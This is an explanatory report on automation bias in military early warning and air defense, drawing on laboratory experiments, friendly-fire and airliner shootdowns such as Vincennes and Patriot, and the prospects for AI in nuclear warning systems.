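*Automation bias* means following a machine's output, or doing nothing because it gives no alert, when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong. Acting on a wrong alert is an error of commission, which officers would have made in November 1979 if they had believed the display and ignored the satellites and radars. Missing something because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission, as when an operator overlooks a strange radar track that the computer hasn't marked as a threat. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice when it is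 right.

### Students and pilots

Much of the early research came from aviation. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment she ran in the late 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map never were.

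The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41 percent of those six on average, while students without it missed 3 percent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 65 percent of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. So warning people that a system can fail doesn't ensure they will check it, especially when they have other work to do.

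Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would have good reason to install the aid, and might not notice that people had become much worse at catching the events the aid missed.

Professional pilots made a similar mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could reveal a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots endorsed the equivalent of the two-sensor rule, saying that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that without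 other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Another of Skitka's experiments compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling people they must check. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

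The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which made that student a weak second reviewer. An assessment conference whose members look at different displays should do better.

In laboratory studies, some people follow a wrong instruction because they don't look at the other evidence. Others look at it but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. A rule that an officer must consult a second display directly addresses only the first problem.

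### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Newer experiments have removed the joystick and other distractions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

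After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten test rounds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the others, they received no advice and their first answer was final. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

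People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with people's prior knowledge and use of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it, while a little knowledge makes them overconfident.

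These differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right. How often the changes were correct is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with a lot of background in AI were correct nearly 70 percent of the time when they changed an answer on an AI's advice. Those with little background were correct only about half the time, so their changes were about as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one.

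Skill mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, and so had good reason to doubt their own answers. A warning officer who knows how the displays normally look should find it easier to disagree with the computer.

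Participants had ten seconds for their first answer in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the pictures in those rounds also hid one of the identifying features completely, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from having less time. The time limit applied to the first answer, before any advice arrived, so the experiment doesn't measure how people behave when they have only seconds to overrule a machine.

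### Are military cadets different?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military because fairly junior personnel would do the task and it required no special expertise. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could work out the right answer from the picture.

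| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52 percent | 77 percent |
| Easier test rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of those rounds | 45.1 percent | 44.4 percent |

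The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. On either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch to correct advice as a rejection of it, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the AI was right in only about half the rounds, so rejections in 45 percent of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of its correct advice. The count probably includes many people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

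The number of rounds supports this reading. If 702 people each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, about 1,560 rounds should have included such advice. The reported total is 1,592, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. The 45 percent therefore combines people who refused a correction they needed with people who didn't need one. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. There is fairly good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better, but little evidence of how either group treats advice that would correct a mistake.

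It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public survey. They knew more about AI and were better at identifying aircraft. The difference in performance remained after adjusting for AI knowledge, skill at identifying aircraft, trust in AI, age and sex, none of which predicted errors by itself. Military training might explain the difference, but so might traits the cadets had before they went to West Point.

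More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. In the experiment, however, it made little difference to the cadets whether advice came from an AI or a human. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying more on a tested adviser would usually be sensible, but here the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A general assurance that a system is reliable can increase people's trust in it even when it fails.

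The design couldn't measure errors of omission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Evidence on what people miss when a machine gives no alert still comes mostly from older work such as Skitka's.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment that comes closest to a decision about nuclear weapons was part of an undergraduate thesis. In it, 113 people responded to five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in military communications. Participants had 105 seconds to read the scenario, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

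One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the student had manipulated its output. One of these groups saw assessments that matched what happened in all four crises, while the other saw an absurdly high rating for one of the low-risk crises.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators didn't suggest much danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Of the people whose AI had always been right before, 31.4 percent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen their AI fail. People with the previously reliable AI also gave higher estimates of the danger, so they weren't just following a recommendation they disbelieved.

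The effect is large, but the groups were small. The percentages and the total are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI, 3 among 34 with no AI, and 4 among 44 who had seen the AI fail. If three of the 11 had decided differently, the rate would have dropped from 31 to 23 percent. The study tested only one scenario, and 68 percent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so people may have been responding to confident advice from any source, not specifically to a machine.

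Participants also had to decide whether to strike first based on a forecast, while a president considering launch on warning would have reports of missiles already in the air. A first strike seems harder to justify, so people might be even more willing to follow an AI that reported an attack already under way. But the higher stakes of a real decision could also make them more careful.

Seeing the AI fail appears to have protected people from following wrong advice, which makes it a promising form of training. But the fifth crisis tested them only with advice that the indicators contradicted. Nobody who had seen the failure then received a correct warning with less obvious evidence behind it, so the experiment can't show whether they had become better at judging the AI or had just stopped believing it.

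### When most alarms are false

Disbelief is also dangerous, because people who have lived through many false alarms may ignore a true one. Most of the research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns warnings to the public. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), a study of emergency messages sent to mobile phones, reviews evidence that repeated false alarms damage trust and make people stop complying. Repetition can also lead people to dismiss a message without taking in what it says. Owners of newer phones can switch off many of the alerts.

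The size of the effect is less certain. *VigiFlood* (2020) reports a survey about flood warnings in which 17.65 percent of respondents said they became less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert. Another 14.71 percent said they were never vigilant, and 58.82 percent said they always were. These percentages match 6, 5 and 20 people out of 34, so the sample was probably tiny. Many respondents had recently been through serious floods. The survey suggests that some people lose interest after a false alarm but most say they don't, so it doesn't show that false alarms make warnings useless.

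Operators of machinery have also ignored true alarms, sometimes with disastrous results, though much of the evidence for this is anecdotal. In experiments, a single failure of an automated aid changes people's later behaviour more than a period of reliable work does. People therefore lose trust in an aid more easily than they gain it, at least over the short time an experiment lasts.

Believing an alarm less after many false ones can be rational, as Bayes' rule shows, but it becomes harmful when people also stop checking. Officers who think an alarm is probably false can still discover an attack if they telephone the radar station, but they would miss it if they just silenced the alarm.

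The chip alarms of June 1980 show how similar these two responses can look from outside. Three days after the first serious false warning, officers correctly dismissed the next one without a threat assessment conference. But if a real attack had begun that afternoon, the people receiving the warning would have had a fresh reason to suspect the computer, and recognizing the attack would have depended on whether they still looked at the sensor data.

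### Why a more reliable system is harder to overrule

People are less likely to disbelieve a more accurate system, but they also tend to defer to it more. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The nuclear crisis experiment fits this pattern, although four correct assessments were enough to encourage deference there.

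A likely explanation is that checking takes effort and seldom finds an error. Skitka's aid made 12 mistakes in 100 events, so a student who checked every event would find an error in about one of every eight. If a system makes one mistake in 10,000 alerts, an operator could check every alert for years without finding one. The operator learns from experience that checking is a waste of time, which is true on almost every day. Someone whose alarms are wrong nine times in ten learns instead not to believe them.

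No level of reliability avoids both problems. Deferring to an accurate system is also partly justified, so it is hard to train people out of it. An officer who believes such a system may be reasoning well and still accept a false warning of attack.

Early-warning crews have an unusual mixture of these experiences. Their sensors regularly detect real missiles in tests and training launches, and are usually right, but no warning of a nuclear attack has ever been true. Crews might therefore learn to trust the computer when it reports a missile and to doubt that the missile is part of an attack. That would help them respond well to a Soviet test launch. It would help less against a fault that fills a screen with missiles that don't exist, because the crew has learned to trust the part of the system that is wrong.

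People have reason to doubt a warning system when it is new, but that reason disappears as the system matures. Stanislav Petrov knew that the satellite system he was judging was "new and untested", as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes. An officer who had seen the same satellites work perfectly for ten years would have found the alarm harder to dismiss.

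### What a shorter deadline adds

People can accept a machine's answer almost instantly but may need minutes to check it, so a shorter deadline should make them defer more. Horowitz and Kahn treat this as established by earlier research. However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, workload and stress can increase or reduce automation bias, depending on the task. Someone in a hurry might, for instance, ignore a complicated recommendation and go with a first impression.

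Participants in the nuclear crisis experiment had 105 seconds to review 25 indicators, or at most about four seconds for each. The group without an AI had the same limit, and 91 percent of them chose not to strike, so lack of time alone did not make most people fire. But the AI's single percentage was much quicker to read than the evidence it was meant to summarise, which may have made it more persuasive. Testing this would have required another group with the same AI and more time.

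Deadlines also favour the default, meaning whatever happens if nobody finishes checking. For a president, the default is usually restraint, since the missiles stay in their silos without an order. People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might make a leader more willing to wait. But in early June 1980, Strategic Air Command's rule for alerting bomber crews favoured believing the display. The same time pressure can therefore lead some people in the chain to act on a false alarm while others do nothing.

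### From the laboratory to the command post

Experts also follow automated systems that are wrong. When software gave radiologists wrong recommendations about mammograms, their accuracy fell at every level of experience. In some tests, experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to miss problems that the automation failed to flag. American air defense crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting a wrong identification by the Patriot missile system and by rejecting a correct one aboard the cruiser *Vincennes*.

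Warning crews have advantages over the people in these experiments. The students in Skitka's experiment checked the gauges while doing a demanding task with a joystick, but at NORAD checking a warning was the main task, and the procedure required a call to the sensor site. The crews also knew far more about their equipment than a survey participant knows about an imaginary AI. They used evidence that contradicted the computer to reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which most of the pilots in the engine-fire test failed to do.

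In a real crisis, people might defer to the system more or less than they did in the experiments. The prospect of killing millions of people should make anyone check more carefully, and senior leaders may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than members of the public. But they would also be under much greater stress, would face evidence more complicated than 25 short statements, and might have years of good experience with the system. The experiments are better evidence that trained people can defer to a faulty machine than of how often they would.

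Leaders may also trust a machine selectively. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop at which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants tended to accept an AI's output when it supported what they already thought and dismiss it when it didn't. Decisions often followed whoever spoke most confidently. The workshop didn't measure these tendencies, but selective trust is worrying because a leader who already expects an attack would be most inclined to trust a false warning of one.

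No experiment has tested a head of state, and most don't closely resemble a president's position. The students and pilots could check the machine against gauges in front of them, but a president on a secure telephone has no gauges and hears a general's assessment, which may itself rest on a computer's output. The closest parallel is probably the people in the aircraft experiments who were advised by a human analyst. They changed their answers about as readily as those advised by an AI, and when Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested, people were more likely to follow the human than the AI. A president might therefore accept a false warning out of trust in a confident officer, without any particular faith in machines.

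## What have military crews done with seconds or minutes to decide?

No nuclear false alarm has led anyone to fire, so the closest examples of crews who fired on a false alarm come from conventional air defense. On July 3, 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. His position was similar to that of a president judging a missile warning, who would depend on the word of a trusted officer. Such cases are well known because the crews were wrong, so they can show how these mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

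### An airliner over the Persian Gulf, July 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used, and was climbing towards Dubai. The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew remembered with data recorded by the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles.

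Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Captain Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

Aircraft carry transponders that answer electronic queries by radio. The mistake began when a sailor queried the new aircraft and received a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code never appeared again. The sailor had left the equipment set to the area around the airfield, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

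Shortly before Rogers gave the order to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. The petty officer's display showed the correct altitude, and so did the display of the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. The adviser passed on the report without checking his display. He later explained that he had relied on people he knew and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers trusted the adviser, and the large screens Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude as it changed.

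Navy medical specialists suggested that the false report might be explained by "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are sure what is happening may reject data that don't fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July weekend and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. But expecting an attack doesn't always lead to such a mistake. The day before, another American ship had warned off an Iranian F-14.

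In their 2024 comparison of Aegis and the Army's Patriot system, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. The official investigation supports only part of that account. The sensor data were accurate, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and that nobody had advertised that it could. The crew therefore had no correct identification from the computer to reject. They acted on a colleague's wrong statement while the correct number was on a screen, which is more a failure to check than a case of algorithm aversion. Similarly, the direct lines from the sensors exposed NORAD's computer errors only because officers looked at the data.

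Checking the altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and hadn't answered repeated warnings. Rogers had declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, though his adviser wanted to, because the ship had detected no electronic emissions confirming that the aircraft was a fighter. He was right to want a second kind of evidence, but he fired at nine miles, still without it, because he thought he couldn't wait any longer. NORAD's two-sensor rule, as Marsh described it, could be abandoned under the same time pressure.

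Both reviewers thought Rogers had made a reasonable decision given what his crew told him. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that no one faced disciplinary action, and that the defense secretary expected psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to their displays.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns, the system itself misidentified the aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and an American F/A-18 on April 2, killing three aircrew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the errors included classifying aircraft as an anti-radar missile and a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired at the radar, which belonged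 to a Patriot battery.

Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve the launch. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. That isn't long enough to rule out a false target, which neighbouring batteries' radars can create, or to ask anyone else about a doubtful one. Cummings and colleagues report that people generally blame the automatic mode for the shootdowns, but Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

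If so, having a human in the loop made no difference. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because people have very little time to judge a ballistic missile. Critics also complained that training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in using judgement. Operators trained this way might be about as likely to approve a wrong launch as to fail to veto one.

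Even a sceptical Patriot crew would have had trouble checking. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radars couldn't reliably compare their tracks, and some batteries had only a weak link to their own battalion headquarters. Much of the evidence the Patriot crews needed was out of reach in the 15 seconds they had, whereas the missing evidence aboard the *Vincennes* was on a screen in front of the adviser.

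The batteries also faced a base-rate problem like the one in nuclear warning. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine and probably destroyed them all. On those figures, two of the 11 targets they fired at were friendly, even though Patriot misidentified only a tiny share of the friendly aircraft it could have observed. The board thought the automatic protocol would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but recommended more operator control when many friendly aircraft were flying.

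### An airliner leaving Tehran, January 2020

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected the United States to hit back. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

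Iran's civil aviation authority gave a fuller explanation in its 2021 final report. The crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees, and an aircraft flying away from the city's airport seemed to be coming towards it. The operator tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the command centre. He fired without the required permission, then fired a second missile.

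This is Iran's account of its own mistake. In an analysis published the same year, a Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but said that Iran hadn't supported its explanation. The team also blamed the authorities for leaving the airspace open to airliners. If the Iranian account is right, civilian flight information could have corrected the error, and the rule requiring permission to launch should have given someone time to check it. But the operator decided alone because the command centre didn't answer, and requiring a second person's approval protects against mistakes only if no answer means no launch.

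### Navy jets over the Red Sea, December 2024

Better equipment and clearer rules have not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit the plane, and another missile narrowly missed the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, puts both launches within about a minute. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

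The Gettysburg's crew mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier's group. Watchstanders thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had labelled the jets "unknown". The data link between ships and aircraft and the system that queries aircraft transponders could have corrected the mistake, but both had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watchstanders didn't know the query system was broken. A crew that thinks this system works will find an aircraft that doesn't identify itself suspicious, even when the fault is on the ship.

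Investigators held the captain most responsible and judged his decision wrong given all the information available to the crew. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

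The 2026 war with Iran has already produced more cases. Kuwaiti air defenses apparently shot down three American F-15Es on March 2, and all six crew members survived (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). On December 4, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after American forces fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. F-16 jet downed*), but it is still investigating. It isn't yet clear from published information whether each incident began with a human error or an equipment fault.

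### When software proposes the target

Approving a target differs from judging an alarm because the target usually isn't about to strike the reviewer. The reviewer can often wait for more information, so a short review is largely the organisation's choice.

The most disputed example is Lavender, software that Israel has used to search data on suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers had at times spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later newspaper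 article, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

Neither account is conclusive, since one rests on anonymous officers and Kahn and colleagues support the other with a single article. The two also conflict less than they seem to. If commanders accept a lower level of confidence, reviewers have less to establish before they approve a strike, and some reviews could become very short. The 20-second figure is best treated as an allegation about some reviews, not an average for all of them.

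Public accounts of American targeting describe its speed better than its accuracy. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Before 2026, an Army corps of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

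Those minutes measure how quickly the information arrived, not how long anyone spent checking it. Commanders could use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to approve more targets. The number of targets suggests that they used at least some of it to approve more, but it doesn't show how often reviewers rejected a proposal or how many approved targets were wrong.

### How far the comparison with a nuclear crisis goes

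The air defense cases are closer to a nuclear warning, because in each of them somebody thought that an attack was already under way.

| Case | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Evidence not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About four minutes, less than one at close range | A climbing aircraft and one stray military code | A fighter descending to attack | Altitude on two displays |
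| Patriot, 2003 | About 15 seconds in automatic mode | Attacking missiles | Apparently the same | Friendly flight data, mostly out of the crews' reach |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Ten seconds, by Iran's account | An aircraft on the wrong bearing | A cruise missile | Civilian flight information |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unclear, but both launches came within about a minute | Two unidentified aircraft | Cruise missiles | Signs that the identification equipment was failing |

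The crews believed they or the people they protected were about to be hit. A president might share that fear, since a missile from a nearby submarine could reach Washington within minutes. But a captain may save the ship by firing at a real attacker, while a president can't stop incoming warheads by launching on warning. The consequences of a mistake differ even more. Rogers had to weigh the lives of several hundred sailors against those of whoever was in the aircraft, so firing might have been defensible if the odds of an attack were roughly even, whereas a nuclear launch would require near certainty.

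All these crews were also in a war or close to one. Most known nuclear false alarms came in peacetime, but a nuclear crisis could easily grow out of a conventional war. Warning officers might then have recently seen real missiles and received intelligence that more were coming. Some extra readiness to believe an alarm would be justified, because attacks would be more likely. But the *Vincennes* case shows that expecting an attack can also stop people from checking. It supports Blair's concern that tension could take the place of a second sensor at NORAD.

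A nuclear crisis would differ most from these cases in how routinely the weapons are used. Air defense crews train to fire within seconds, and in automatic mode a Patriot battery fires if its operators do nothing. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and American missiles stay in their silos unless the president orders a launch. This is a good reason to expect a president to hesitate more than a ship's captain would. It applies less to the people below the president, who routinely hold assessment conferences and rehearse launches. In 1980, they had bomber crews start their engines in response to a false warning.

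Nuclear warnings also pass through several command posts, while the board said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Having more reviewers helps only if they look at separate evidence. Three other people aboard the *Vincennes* supported the report that the airliner was descending, but it wasn't clear that they had reached that conclusion independently. A president on a conference call could likewise hear several officers agree when only one of them had looked at the sensor data.

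## Does AI in early warning give the reviewer more time or less?

AI is unlikely to confirm an attack much sooner than older computers could, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the missile to rise into a radar's view. It could save more time by helping officers explain a false alarm. Reviewers would then have longer to think only if governments left the saved minutes for review and people could check the software's conclusion before the deadline.

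"AI in early warning" can mean three jobs. Software can classify a sensor signal, for example by judging whether a patch of heat is a rocket motor. It can combine data from many sources into one assessment. Or it can serve as a decision-support system, advising people on what is happening and how to respond.

### What is in use, planned or proposed

Two American accounts seem to disagree about what AI is already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that "simpler forms of AI" already help run early-warning sensors, though it doesn't say which ones. But Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command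 systems. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as AI, since warning computers have matched heat signatures automatically for decades.

Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, is a newer addition. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or something else, and is meant to reduce false tracks.

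American plans for data fusion are more recent. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request with a deadline of September 24, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. On using AI for advice, the head of Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people.

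The public evidence from China is mostly research papers. Richter and Tom cite studies from the Air Force Early Warning Academy on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang have tried combining several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with less human work. Many published designs are never installed, so these papers are better evidence of interest than of deployment. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has a system that would retaliate automatically. In 2021, a Chinese expert argued against such a system in the army's newspaper, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

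Russia is the hardest of the three to assess. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists it among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. That promise concerns the launch decision, so it doesn't reveal whether software already sorts Russian satellite and radar signals.

| Use | United States | Russia | China |
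|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying signals | Simple forms reportedly in use, machine learning in development in 2024 | Unclear | Research on satellite false alarms |
| Fusing sources | Pentagon sought proposals in September 2026 | Unclear | Research on recognising missiles with several sensors |
| Advising on responses | Strategic Command plans to use AI to speed up decisions | Unclear | Unclear, though automatic retaliation seems unlikely |

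### How many minutes could AI save?

The case for AI is that it can find patterns in large amounts of data faster than people can. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that this could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

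In Marsh's timeline, which uses figures from 1985, the computer evaluation and the commander's assessment took half a minute each, so software that made both instant would give the president about one more minute. That would add little to the 14 to 21 minutes left after a launch from a silo, but it would be a large gain against a missile launched from a submarine, which left three minutes at best. Faster computers have probably achieved part of this gain already.

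The remaining delays are mostly physical, and better software can't make a missile climb into a radar's view any faster.

Explaining false alarms sooner would help more than lengthening the decision window. With the 3.5-minute average that Barrett and colleagues used for an assessment conference, about one conference in 17 would outlast a ten-minute window. Adding a minute to the window would reduce that to one in 23, while taking a minute off the average conference would reduce it to one in 55. However, this assumes that AI would shorten the hard cases too. If it cleared routine test launches in seconds but didn't help with the hard cases, the average would fall but just as many conferences would run past the deadline.

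Software that compared each new track with a list of planned launches could have suggested the explanation for some past alarms at once, provided someone had put the launches on the list. In 1995, Norway's notice about its research rocket never reached Russian radar operators, and in 1962 nobody told the Moorestown crew about the test launch from Florida.

The computer errors at NORAD are a harder test for AI. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several false alarms and suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors. But in 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working, and the false data came from computers further along the chain. A program that monitored only the sensors would have found nothing wrong. To catch the faulty chip, a program would have had to notice that command posts were receiving different missile counts.

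### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Warning satellites have recorded many real launches, but never a nuclear attack on a country with a warning system. A program can therefore learn from real data to recognize a missile by its rocket motor, but not to tell whether a group of missiles is the start of a nuclear war.

Data from other crises may not fill the gap. Messmer warns that a system trained on them would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear crisis, and that crisis data also differ from peacetime data. In a crisis, both sides may move their forces, crews may change their sensor settings, and conventional missiles may already be flying. Software trained only on peacetime data would first operate under these conditions when a mistake could do the most harm.

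Engineers can simulate attacks instead, and DIU favours companies in its request that can generate or use synthetic data. But a simulated attack contains only what its designers expect. Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles because he expected an attack to involve hundreds. A program trained only on massive attacks might have rejected that warning too, but it might also reject a warning of a real attack that began with a few missiles.

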